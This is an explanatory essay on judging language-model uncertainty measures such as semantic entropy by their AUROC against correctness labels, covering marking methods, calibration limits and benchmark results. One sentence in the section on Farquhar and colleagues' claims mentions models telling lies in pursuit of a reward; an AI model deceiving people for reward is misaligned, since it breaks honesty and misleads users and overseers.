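# AUROC against correctness labels as evidence for a language model uncertainty measure

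## Uncertainty measures, correctness labels and AUROC

Large language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions just as fluently whether or not they have the facts. An uncertainty measure is a number computed for a model's answer, or for the question itself, that should be higher when the model is less sure. If the measure works, a system can use it to hold back a doubtful answer or pass the question to a person.

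Researchers can't directly observe how unsure a language model is, so they usually test an uncertainty measure by checking it against whether the model's answers are right. A good measure is expected to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a number between 0 and 1, summarizes how well it does this. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this test as established practice. Researchers cite a high AUROC in support of several conclusions, some much stronger than others, and the differences are hard to see without knowing how the test works.

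### From a question to a score and a label

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ran a version of this test that later teams have copied. They drew 400 test questions from each of five collections that come with reference answers, covering trivia, general knowledge from Wikipedia, the life sciences, real Google queries and elementary arithmetic word problems. A language model answered every question ten times at temperature 1 and once more at temperature 0.1. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of words. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks its most likely wording, so Farquhar and colleagues treated the eleventh answer as the model's best attempt. They computed the uncertainty score from the first ten answers and gave the eleventh a correctness label, "right" or "wrong",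 by comparing it with the reference answer.

Each question then had an uncertainty score and a correctness label, and the AUROC measured how well the scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones. This test needs enough wrong answers, so Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages containing the answers that some question datasets provide. With those passages, the models answered too accurately for a meaningful study of errors.

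The design has changed little, though details vary between teams. Xia and colleagues sampled twenty answers, while Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) labels the first answer the model generates, with no separate low-temperature attempt. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) still takes one answer at temperature 0.1, labels it against a reference, and computes an AUROC from the labels and scores.

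### Five measures

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program picks one. The simplest uncertainty measure multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a sequence probability of 0.36. Researchers flip the sign of this number to get an uncertainty score, so that less probable answers count as more uncertain.

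Long answers fare badly under this rule, because every further token multiplies the total by a number below one. An answer of six tokens that runs through the same three probabilities twice gets only 0.13. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging. For an answer of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, it is

exp( −(1/L) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L) ),

which comes to about 1.41 for the short answer and the long one alike. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token it wrote a probability of 100%.

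Other measures prompt the model to assess its own answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True). They showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and took the probability that the model gave to option (A). In a variant, the prompt also lists several of the model's own sampled answers for comparison. Verbalised confidence uses no token probabilities, because the model states how confident it is in its output. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, requested the answer and the confidence either together or in two successive steps. They also had the model choose a phrase such as "almost certain", which they converted into a number using a survey of 123 people. P(True) and verbalised confidence both measure confidence, so a researcher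 who wants uncertainty subtracts them from 1.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) observed in *Semantic Uncertainty* that a model may split its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", which mean the same thing. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads, so entropy over exact wordings counts this split as uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues therefore proposed semantic entropy, which is calculated by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, adding up the probabilities within each group, and taking the entropy over the groups. A second language model checks whether two answers share a meaning, which they do if each implies the other in the context of the question.

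In one of their examples, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is about 0.94. Grouping the first two answers gives them a combined probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to about 0.33.

The calculation is even simpler when token probabilities are not available. Suppose that ten sampled answers fall into meaning groups of 6, 3 and 1. Farquhar and colleagues take the share of answers in each group as its probability, and call the result discrete semantic entropy:

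−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, and ten answers with ten meanings give ln 10, about 2.30. The standard version weights the groups by the model's token probabilities, averaged over tokens to adjust for length. The 2023 paper instead used an unweighted average of the logarithms of the group probabilities. Because the formulas differ, scores from the two papers are not directly comparable. OATML, the Oxford research group that published both papers, reports in its blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the later formula works much better.

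Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The grouping step counted these as different meanings, so the method reported uncertainty where there was probably none.

The sum above doesn't refer to any particular answer, so semantic entropy is a property of a question and a model at given sampling settings. An answer from the group of six and the lone answer in the group of one both have the score 0.90, even if one is right and the other wrong. Sequence probability, perplexity, P(True) and verbalised confidence each apply to a single answer, and can differ between two answers to the same question. The standard test doesn't account for this difference, since it compares the entropy of the question with the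 label of a single answer.

Farquhar and colleagues also designed semantic entropy to detect only some errors. They call these confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change when the model answers again. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. If a model has learned a falsehood and repeats it ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is 0, but the answer is still labelled incorrect.

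### Who decides what is right

With thousands of answers to label, researchers mostly use an automatic marker, a program that compares the model's answer with a reference answer, rather than labelling by hand. For example, one trivia question used by Farquhar and colleagues is which European country has fado as its national music, and the reference answer is "Portugal".

The oldest kind of marker matches strings. It accepts "Portugal" but rejects "Fado is the national music of Portugal", although both answers are correct. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) checked answers by hand and found that most of this marker's failures come from such differences in wording.

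Markers based on text similarity are more lenient. The best known is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the answer and by the length of the reference, then takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions to give a score between 0 and 1. Kuhn and colleagues accepted any answer that scored above 0.3. If the reference is "George Washington", the answer "It was George Washington" scores 0.67 and correctly passes. But if the reference is "1 October 1998", the answer "1 October 1989" also scores 0.67 and passes, although it is wrong by nine years. The full sentence about fado shares one word with its reference, scores 0.25, and fails. Other similarity markers compare numerical representations of the two texts, called embeddings, and also accept any answer that scores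 above a cut-off.

Farquhar and colleagues found that word overlap failed in this way when models answered in sentences, so they used an LLM judge. This is a language model, in their case GPT-4, that receives the question, the reference and the answer, and judges whether the answer and the reference mean the same in context. Such a judge should handle the sentence about fado correctly, but it can err when two terms are close in meaning. OATML mentions that its grouping step once treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, although the question was what encephalitis inflames. A judge that made the same mistake would accept "central nervous system" as correct. Some teams instead use a smaller model trained specifically to recognise implication, as *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) does.

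The older methods of marking answers remain in use. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty*, from February 2026, uses ROUGE-L for three standard question datasets. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out that AUROC needs binary labels, so anyone who uses a similarity score must first choose a threshold. Published thresholds for ROUGE-L range from 0.1 to 1.0.

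### AUROC as a probability over pairs

With scores and labels in hand, the definition is short. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. (Kuhn and colleagues give the definition with the direction reversed, evidently a slip.)

Suppose a model gives three right answers, with uncertainty scores of 0.0, 0.3 and 0.9, and two wrong answers, with scores of 0.6 and 1.2. These form six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer at 1.2 scores higher than all three right answers, and the wrong answer at 0.6 scores higher than two of them. The wrong answer therefore has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the right answer at 0.9 had scored 0.6 instead, its tie with the wrong answer would have counted as half a pair, and the AUROC would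 have been 5.5/6.

Ties are common with semantic entropy because every question on which all the samples agree gets an entropy of exactly 0. The rule for scoring ties therefore matters, and the formula in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* gives them no credit.

The name refers to the area under a curve. Suppose a system flags every answer whose score exceeds a threshold. The curve plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged as the threshold falls from high to low. In the example, the system first flags a wrong answer at 1.2, then a right answer at 0.9, then the other wrong answer at 0.6. The area under the resulting staircase is again 5/6. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. In their example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point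 scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans form 2,958 pairs, and the area of 0.893 is the share of those pairs in which the abnormal scan got the higher rating, with ties counting half.

An AUROC of 1.0 means every wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than every right one. At 0.5, the scores rank wrong answers above right ones no more often than chance. Below 0.5, right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

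Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, adopted AUROC to evaluate how well neural networks' errors can be predicted. They argued that accuracy was inadequate for this, because if a network is right 95% of the time, a detector that never flags anything is also right 95% of the time. Any other detector needs a threshold, and where to put it depends on how one weighs missed errors against false alarms, which will differ between a hospital and a quiz website. AUROC covers all thresholds at once. It also uses only the order of the scores, so it can compare language model uncertainty measures that have different scales, such as perplexity (from 1 with no upper limit), semantic entropy over ten samples (up to about 2.30) and verbalised confidence (a percentage). A threshold is still needed, however, to label answers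 as correct or incorrect when they are marked by similarity to a reference answer.

The abbreviation AUC often means AUROC, but in the tables of Tian and colleagues it means the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered.

### Four claims

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) groups tests of uncertainty measures by purpose, including ranking, calibration and decisions, and puts AUROC under ranking. In practice, researchers and readers use AUROC to support at least four different claims.

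The most modest claim is that the measure is a useful filter. Xia and colleagues describe a system that replaces an answer with "I do not know" whenever confidence falls below a threshold, and OATML suggests refusing doubtful questions or getting extra help with them. For this purpose, it does not matter why the score predicts errors, as long as it keeps predicting them on the questions the system will receive. Farquhar and colleagues also report how accurate the remaining answers become as the system refuses more questions, which is more direct evidence than AUROC because it is closer to what a user would notice. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a second metric because AUROC is not ideal when errors are much rarer or much more common than correct answers.

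A second claim is that one measure outperforms another. Papers that introduce a new measure nearly always make this claim. For example, Kuhn and colleagues presented semantic entropy as more predictive of accuracy than comparable baselines. For this claim, the difference between the AUROCs matters more than the size of each. The comparison is fair only if the labels are not biased toward either measure.

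The third claim is that the score can be read as a probability, so that a confidence of 70% means a 70% chance of being right. This requires calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Kadavath and colleagues note in their glossary that AUROC does not measure calibration. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a network that read handwritten digits. Its probabilities separated right from wrong readings with an AUROC of 0.97, yet it gave its wrong readings an average probability of 86%. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) treats producing an uncertainty score and producing a true probability of success as separate goals.

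The last claim is the strongest: that the measure reports how uncertain the model itself is. It often slips in without argument. 

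## What the mathematics of AUROC settles

The definition of AUROC settles part of the argument over these claims without any experiment. We assume for now that every correctness label is right. We also use confidence instead of uncertainty because it is easier to work with, so a higher score means an answer is more likely to be right. Reversing the scale does not change the AUROC, provided that a pair now counts as correctly ordered when the right answer scores higher.

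### Only the order counts

AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it stays the same if a researcher halves every confidence, squares it, takes its logarithm or makes any other change that preserves the order.

In *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, Cook (2007) gives cardiologists an extreme example in which a model assigns a risk of 0.52 to every patient who will fall ill and 0.51 to every patient who won't. Its AUROC is 1.0 because every sick patient ranks above every healthy one. A language model confidence score that gave 0.52 to every correct answer and 0.51 to every wrong one would also separate them perfectly. But anyone who read 0.51 as a probability would expect about half of the answers with that score to be correct, when all of them would be wrong.

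A perfectly calibrated score can also fail to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose that a language model answers 70% of questions correctly and a program gives every answer a confidence of 70%. The program is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the answers with that confidence are correct. But every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. Even a high AUROC is not evidence that a score can be read as a probability. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting where language models succeed and fail, uses AUROC but warns that a miscalibrated score can still get a high one.

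The same property makes some bad probabilities easy to repair. Given enough labelled answers, a researcher can calculate the share that is right at each score and use that share in place of the score. In Cook's example, 0.52 would become 1 and 0.51 would become 0. So a high AUROC suggests that someone could build an informative probability from the score, at least for questions like the labelled ones. Semantic entropy is measured in nats, so it needs such a conversion before it can serve as a probability.

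### The AUROC of a perfectly calibrated score

A perfectly calibrated score can have a low or high AUROC, depending on how much its values vary. The exact relation takes only a few steps to derive.

Let S be the confidence in a randomly chosen answer, and suppose it is perfectly calibrated, so that a share s of the answers with confidence s is right. The average of S is then the overall accuracy, m. Pick two answers independently, one with confidence s and the other with a lower confidence t. The scores rank them correctly if the first is right and the second wrong, which has probability s(1 − t). They rank them incorrectly if the first is wrong and the second right, which has probability t(1 − s). The difference between these probabilities is s − t. For confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the probabilities are 0.32 and 0.12, and the difference is 0.20.

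Averaged over all pairs, correct orderings therefore exceed wrong ones by E|S − S′|, where S′ is an independent copy of S and E stands for the average. This is simply the average gap between the confidences of two random answers. AUROC uses only the pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and the probability of drawing such a pair is 2m(1 − m). Among these pairs, the shares in the correct order, in the wrong order and tied add up to 1. The correct share plus half the tied share is therefore 1/2 plus half the difference between the correct and wrong shares. That gives

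AUROC = 1/2 + E|S − S′| / (4m(1 − m)).

The same result follows from formulas that Wüthrich (2022), in *Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration*, gives for the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. For right and wrong answers, the Gini index of a score is twice its AUROC minus 1. Wu and Lee (2014), in *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, explain the index as a comparison with an error-free model. A calibrated score that never erred would give 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, so its average gap would be 2m(1 − m). The Gini index is the actual average gap divided by 2m(1 − m).

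Four cases show how much the AUROC of a perfectly calibrated score can vary:

| Confidences | Accuracy m | Average gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Half at 0.6, half at 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| All at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |

Counting pairs confirms the third row. Of the 50 answers with confidence 0.6, 30 are right and 20 are wrong. Of the 50 with confidence 0.8, 40 are right and 10 are wrong. Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 800 pairs and the lower confidence in 300, and the other 1,000 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (800 + 500)/2,100, or 0.62.

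Medical statisticians have known about this ceiling for decades. Cook credits Diamond with showing in 1992 that a perfectly calibrated model reaches an AUROC of at most 0.83 when risks are spread evenly, and Gail and Pfeiffer with showing in 2005 that the limit depends on the distribution of risk. Van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients and the pitfalls of selecting an optimal prediction model*, checked this by simulation. He assigned a risk to each of 100,000 imaginary patients, let each fall ill with exactly that probability, and repeated this 1,000 times. The AUROC was 0.83 for evenly spread risks, 0.67 for risks that followed a bell curve around 50%, and 0.93 for risks concentrated near 0% and 100%. Medical researchers often call an AUROC of 0.67 poor or moderate, even though the scores in this simulation were the patients' true risks.

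A low AUROC does not by itself show that a measure has misreported a model's uncertainty. A language model might be asked, over many draws, the colour of a marble drawn at random from a bag of seven red and three blue. It answers "red" every time, with a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) of 0.7. It could hardly do better, but its credence has an AUROC of 0.5 because the credence is the same for right and wrong answers. Even perfect credences have an AUROC of 0.5 when all the questions are equally hard.

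One could object that an answer about fado or BSkyB, unlike a draw from a bag, is already right or wrong, so an ideal score would be 0 or 1. Cook similarly distinguishes diagnosing a disease that a patient already has from predicting one that may develop. In diagnosis, calibration and discrimination can both be perfect. Checking a language model's answers looks more like diagnosis, and a program that could consult an encyclopedia might come close to an AUROC of 1.0.

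But the ceiling depends on the information available to the scorer. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) defines the ideal uncertainty score as the probability of error given the information available to the measure, such as the question, the token probabilities or a set of sampled answers. For fixed information, the formula gives the highest AUROC that any score can reach. The encyclopedia raises this ceiling by adding facts that the model may lack, which makes the program better at finding errors but not at measuring the model's uncertainty.

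### Comparing measures, datasets and models

AUROC is best justified for comparing several measures on the same answers from the same model. Wüthrich proves that the true probability given the available information is the only calibrated score with the highest Gini index. Choosing the calibrated score with the highest AUROC is therefore a sensible way to look for the best one. The guarantee fails without calibration, because any order-preserving distortion of the true probability has the same AUROC.

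That theorem concerns the best possible score, so it is less useful for comparing two scores that both fall short of it. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) splits the Gini index of a calibrated score into two terms. One is an average loss whose weights depend on the distribution of the score's values. Two scores with different distributions therefore have different loss functions, and the paper concludes that this term cannot fairly compare them.

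Two models can also differ little in AUROC but a lot in the probabilities they assign. Cook describes data on nearly 27,000 women, in which adding HDL cholesterol to a model of heart disease raised the AUROC only from 0.77 to 0.78. Yet about a third of the women whose ten-year risk had been estimated at between 5% and 20% moved to a different risk category, nearly always a more accurate one. In a simulation, Wu and Lee added a marker that was most informative about patients near the average risk, where the original model was least decisive. The predictions for many of those patients moved towards a clear yes or no, but the AUROC rose only from 0.822 to 0.844. The AUROC therefore doesn't show whether a new uncertainty measure that beats an old one by 0.02 is a much better guide to individual answers or hardly better at all.

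Chance also produces differences of this size. Hanley and McNeil calculated a standard error of 0.032 for an AUROC of 0.893 from 109 brain scans. The AUROCs of two equally good readers, each rating a separate set of that size, could easily differ by 0.04.

Comparisons between datasets are harder to defend. In *Evaluating Health Risk Models*, Whittemore (2009) constructed two imaginary populations. Both had an average disease risk of 10% and individual risks ranging from 2% to 74%, but the risks varied much more in one. A perfect model, which gave every person their true risk, had an AUROC of 0.60 in the more uniform population and 0.83 in the more varied one. She then compared two imperfect models. The better model had the higher AUROC within each population, but its AUROC in the more uniform population (0.599) was far below the worse model's in the more varied one (0.806).

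Datasets of questions can differ in the same way. A confidence score can separate correct from incorrect answers more easily on a dataset that mixes school arithmetic with obscure dates than on one made up of trivia of similar difficulty. In Van Dalen's medical example, a risk score that includes age may look excellent in a population aged 19 to 80 and poor in one aged 70 to 80, although its estimates are no less accurate for the older patients.

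AUROCs are not comparable between language models even when the models answer the same questions. Suppose that a strong model has a 90% chance of being right on every question, while a weaker one has a 90% chance on half of them and a 30% chance on the rest. Each model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right. The strong model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.50 and the weaker model's has 0.81. The weaker model scores higher only because its chance of being right varies between questions.

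*PredictaBoard* argues that AUROC suits comparisons between cases with different proportions of right and wrong answers. If a researcher discards half of the wrong answers at random, the expected AUROC stays the same, because the remaining wrong answers have the same distribution of scores. This makes AUROC more stable than accuracy, which changes with the proportions. But datasets and models rarely differ only in these proportions. A more accurate model usually makes different mistakes, not a random sample of the old ones. Cook makes the same point about medical tests, which tend to detect severe cases more easily than mild ones, so their performance depends on the mix of patients.

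An AUROC of 0.80 on one dataset and 0.70 on another therefore does not show that a measure works better on the first. A fairer comparison would at least report the accuracy and the distribution of scores for each dataset, and would test the measure against other measures on the same answers.

### From a curve to a filter

Even on a single dataset, AUROC does not show how well a filter will work. Its defenders don't expect it to, and value it because it doesn't depend on any one user's threshold. Hanley and McNeil add that the pairwise interpretation requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Zhu and colleagues define their ideal score as a probability but still evaluate by ranking, because they argue that ranking determines how useful a score is for detecting errors. Most of the field also evaluates by ranking. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, found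 AUROC in about 60% of 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation.

A user, however, has to pick one threshold, and two measures with the same AUROC can perform differently there. Suppose measure A gives half of the wrong answers higher uncertainty than all other answers, and mixes the remaining wrong answers randomly with the right ones. Measure B gives half of the right answers lower uncertainty than all other answers, and mixes the rest randomly. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. A quiz website can use measure A to remove half of its errors without losing any right answers, which it can't do with measure B. A hospital that wants to release only answers that are certain to be right needs measure B, because it can release half of the right answers with no errors among them. With measure A, even the answers with the lowest uncertainty are a mix of right and wrong.

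The value of a filter also depends on how often the model is wrong. Take a threshold that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and suppose that these two rates stay fixed while the model's accuracy changes. For every 1,000 answers, the results are:

| Accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Accepted answers that are wrong | Flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
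| 50% | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 20% | 80% |
| 80% | 160 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 5.9% | 50% |
| 95% | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 1.3% | 17% |

At 50% accuracy, one in five accepted answers is wrong, which would be too many for most purposes. At 95%, the accepted answers are very reliable, but about five in every six flagged answers are right, so a person reviewing them would spend most of the time checking correct answers. The AUROC is the same in all three rows if the score distributions for right and wrong answers don't change. *Criteria for Assessment of Performance of Cancer Risk Prediction Models* (Pfeiffer, 2004) gives a more extreme medical example. If 1% of people have a disease and a test detects 95% of the sick and clears 95% of the healthy, about 84% of the people it flags are healthy.

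Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) object to AUROC in radiology because it doesn't account for how common a disease is or how much worse one kind of error is than the other. In their data on computer-assisted bowel scans, most of the area under the curve came from parts where they had no patients. Something similar can happen with semantic entropy. When many answers are tied at an entropy of 0, the last stretch of the curve is a straight line produced by the rule for ties, and no threshold can separate those answers.

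They recommend net benefit instead, which puts a price on each error. Pfeiffer (2024), in *Absolute Risk*, sets out the method. Suppose that letting a wrong answer through costs three times as much as withholding a right one. The cheapest policy is then to withhold an answer whenever its probability of being wrong exceeds 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. This cut-off depends only on the costs, but using it requires a calibrated probability, which a high AUROC does not guarantee. If w is the share of answers that are wrong and t the cut-off, then

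net benefit = w × (share of wrong answers flagged) − (1 − w) × (share of right answers flagged) × t/(1 − t).

The filter in the table has a net benefit of about 0.37 at 50% accuracy, which is better than accepting everything (0) or refusing everything (0.33). At 95% accuracy its net benefit is about −0.02. Catching 40 wrong answers prevents 120 units of loss, but withholding 190 right ones causes 190, so the user would do better with no filter. A stricter threshold, which withholds fewer answers, might still help. That depends on how the measure orders the few most doubtful answers, and AUROC averages that part of the ranking with all the rest.

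## The benchmark evidence for semantic entropy

Most of the evidence for semantic entropy comes from question-answering benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with reference answers. Two papers from the same Oxford group established this approach. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023 and tested its AUROC on two datasets, and Farquhar and colleagues published a larger version of the test in *Nature* in 2024. Benchmark results from 2026, which cover newer models and other rival measures, are less favourable to semantic entropy.

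### The first test

Kuhn and colleagues used Meta's OPT language models, in sizes from 2.7 billion to 30 billion parameters. They took about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which requires the model to answer trivia from memory, and CoQA, which asks about a passage the model can read. For each question they sampled ten answers, and they also graded a separate answer using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3. By this measure, the largest model got 51% of TriviaQA and 82% of CoQA right.

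For that model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. The next best measure was entropy over exact wordings, adjusted for answer length, with 0.80 and 0.75. P(True), entropy without the length adjustment, and the average word overlap between sampled answers all scored lower.

Counting the different meanings among the ten answers, a much cruder measure, came close to semantic entropy on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.79, but reached only 0.66 on CoQA. The model produced an average of 3.9 different meanings for the TriviaQA questions it got wrong and 1.9 for those it got right. So on TriviaQA, most of semantic entropy's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones came from disagreement between the samples, and the entropy formula added a little.

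The results also depended on the sampling temperature, with semantic entropy doing best at 0.5. At high temperatures on CoQA, entropy over exact wordings did better than semantic entropy, because many answers became nonsense and the program could no longer group them reliably. Its grouping decisions were right only 61% of the time at a temperature of 1.5, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures.

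Kuhn and colleagues argued that AUROC suits free-text answers better than the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). To calculate a Brier score, they would have needed the total probability of every possible wording of the right answer, which they considered intractable. This argument became somewhat weaker a year later, because discrete semantic entropy estimates the probability of a meaning from the share of sampled answers that express it, but AUROC remained in use.

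### The *Nature* study

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. They ran each model on the five datasets described earlier, for 30 combinations. The models answered in full sentences, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations.

| Measure | Average AUROC |
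|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Embedding regression is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether the model will answer correctly. Farquhar and colleagues trained it on labelled answers and put up to 20 labelled examples in the P(True) prompt. Semantic entropy used no labelled examples and still beat both. Embedding regression did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, a realistic situation for a deployed system.

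Semantic entropy's AUROC was about 0.10 higher than that of entropy over exact wordings, a much larger lead than in 2023. Sentences offer more ways to express one meaning than short phrases do, so grouping by meaning should help more. Farquhar and colleagues had also changed the formula and fixed software bugs that, according to their blog post, had made the 2023 results much worse.

Semantic entropy's AUROC was also consistent across model families and sizes, staying between 0.78 and 0.81. But P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, and Farquhar and colleagues noted that it might become more competitive for very capable models.

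The researchers also tested semantic entropy on longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The researchers split the biographies into 150 factual claims and checked each by hand, finding 45 false. For every claim, a program generated six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each one three times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over the six questions. This score had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

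A University of Oxford news release (2024) described the method as much better than "all previous methods" at spotting questions that a model was likely to get wrong. But the paper compared it with only a few strong baselines, which did not include perplexity, one of the simplest measures.

Later researchers took AUROC as the target to match. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) tried to reduce the computation that semantic entropy requires. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of entropy, because a meaning with a 5% probability is missing from about 60% of ten-sample sets. They combined the samples with prior expectations about how many meanings a question has, and drew more samples for harder questions. They matched the AUROC of the 2024 method with 59% of its samples.

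### What Farquhar and colleagues claimed

Although the *Nature* paper's title refers to hallucinations, Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers that change from sample to sample. They exclude answers that are consistently wrong because the training data were wrong, lies that a model tells in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They state that the method does not guarantee factual answers.

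Their correctness labels, however, covered errors of every kind, so they described their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. Suppose 30% of the wrong answers were systematic errors, and semantic entropy ranked these against right answers no better than chance. An overall AUROC of 0.79 would then require an AUROC of about 0.91 for the other 70%, since 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.79.

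This reasoning is sound, but the bound is less informative than it seems. A wrong answer counts as a confabulation if it changes between samples, and semantic entropy measures how much answers change between samples, so a high AUROC for confabulations alone is almost guaranteed by the definition. The more substantive finding would be that confabulations make up a large share of errors.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must be a principal kind of error, because semantic entropy beats embedding regression even though embedding regression can learn to recognise any kind. But embedding regression might also have done worse because it was a simple classifier trained on only 400 questions per dataset.

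They also suggest that language models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had argued. That claim is about the model itself and needs more support than a correlation between a score and errors.

### Refusing the most uncertain questions

In selective answering, a system answers only the questions on which its uncertainty is low enough. Farquhar and colleagues measured the benefit with rejection accuracy, the accuracy on the questions that remain after the system refuses the most uncertain ones. If the uncertainty measure works, this accuracy rises as the system refuses more questions. They summarised the rejection accuracy curve by the area under it (AURAC), and semantic entropy had the best average on this metric too.

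As a rough illustration, a model might answer 60% of questions correctly and refuse the 20% it is most uncertain about. If the uncertainty scores of its right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, accuracy on the remaining questions rises to about 69% with an AUROC of 0.79 and about 66% with an AUROC of 0.69. Refusing at random would leave accuracy at 60%, and a perfect measure would raise it to 75%. Semantic entropy's higher AUROC would therefore add about three percentage points of accuracy, but it requires generating ten extra answers to every question.

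In the biographies, 70% of the claims were true. A perfect filter that removed a fifth of the claims, all of them false, would have raised this to 87.5%. Semantic entropy left the most accurate set of claims when the system rejected less than a fifth of them. Beyond that point, P(True) did slightly better despite its lower AUROC.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that AURAC is more sensitive than AUROC to the model's accuracy. If a model is right with frequency a, a useless measure has an AURAC of a, and a perfect one has a(1 − ln a). A perfect measure thus gets 0.91 on a model that is right 60% of the time, barely more than the 0.90 a useless measure gets on a model that is right 90% of the time. Like AUROC, AURAC is best for comparing measures on the same answers.

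### A wider benchmark in 2026

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 error detectors on 17 datasets, including question answering, summarisation, programming and the use of software tools. Every detector scored the same answers, and GPT-4o-mini assigned the correctness labels. Semantic entropy did poorly. The table shows its average AUROC for the four main models, alongside four of the other detectors.

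| Measure | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SAPLMA (trained classifier) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Like embedding regression, SAPLMA predicts errors from the model's internal state, but here it used a larger classifier and, on most datasets, more training examples. Semantic entropy beat such classifiers in 2024, and SAPLMA's strong results weaken the argument that it did so because most errors are confabulations.

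Perplexity scored higher than semantic entropy for all four models, even on TriviaQA, where semantic entropy scored between 0.71 and 0.79 and perplexity between 0.76 and 0.91. Perplexity was also much faster. On Llama 3.2 3B, scoring 100 answers took about 4.5 seconds with perplexity and 444 seconds with semantic entropy, mostly because semantic entropy requires extra samples.

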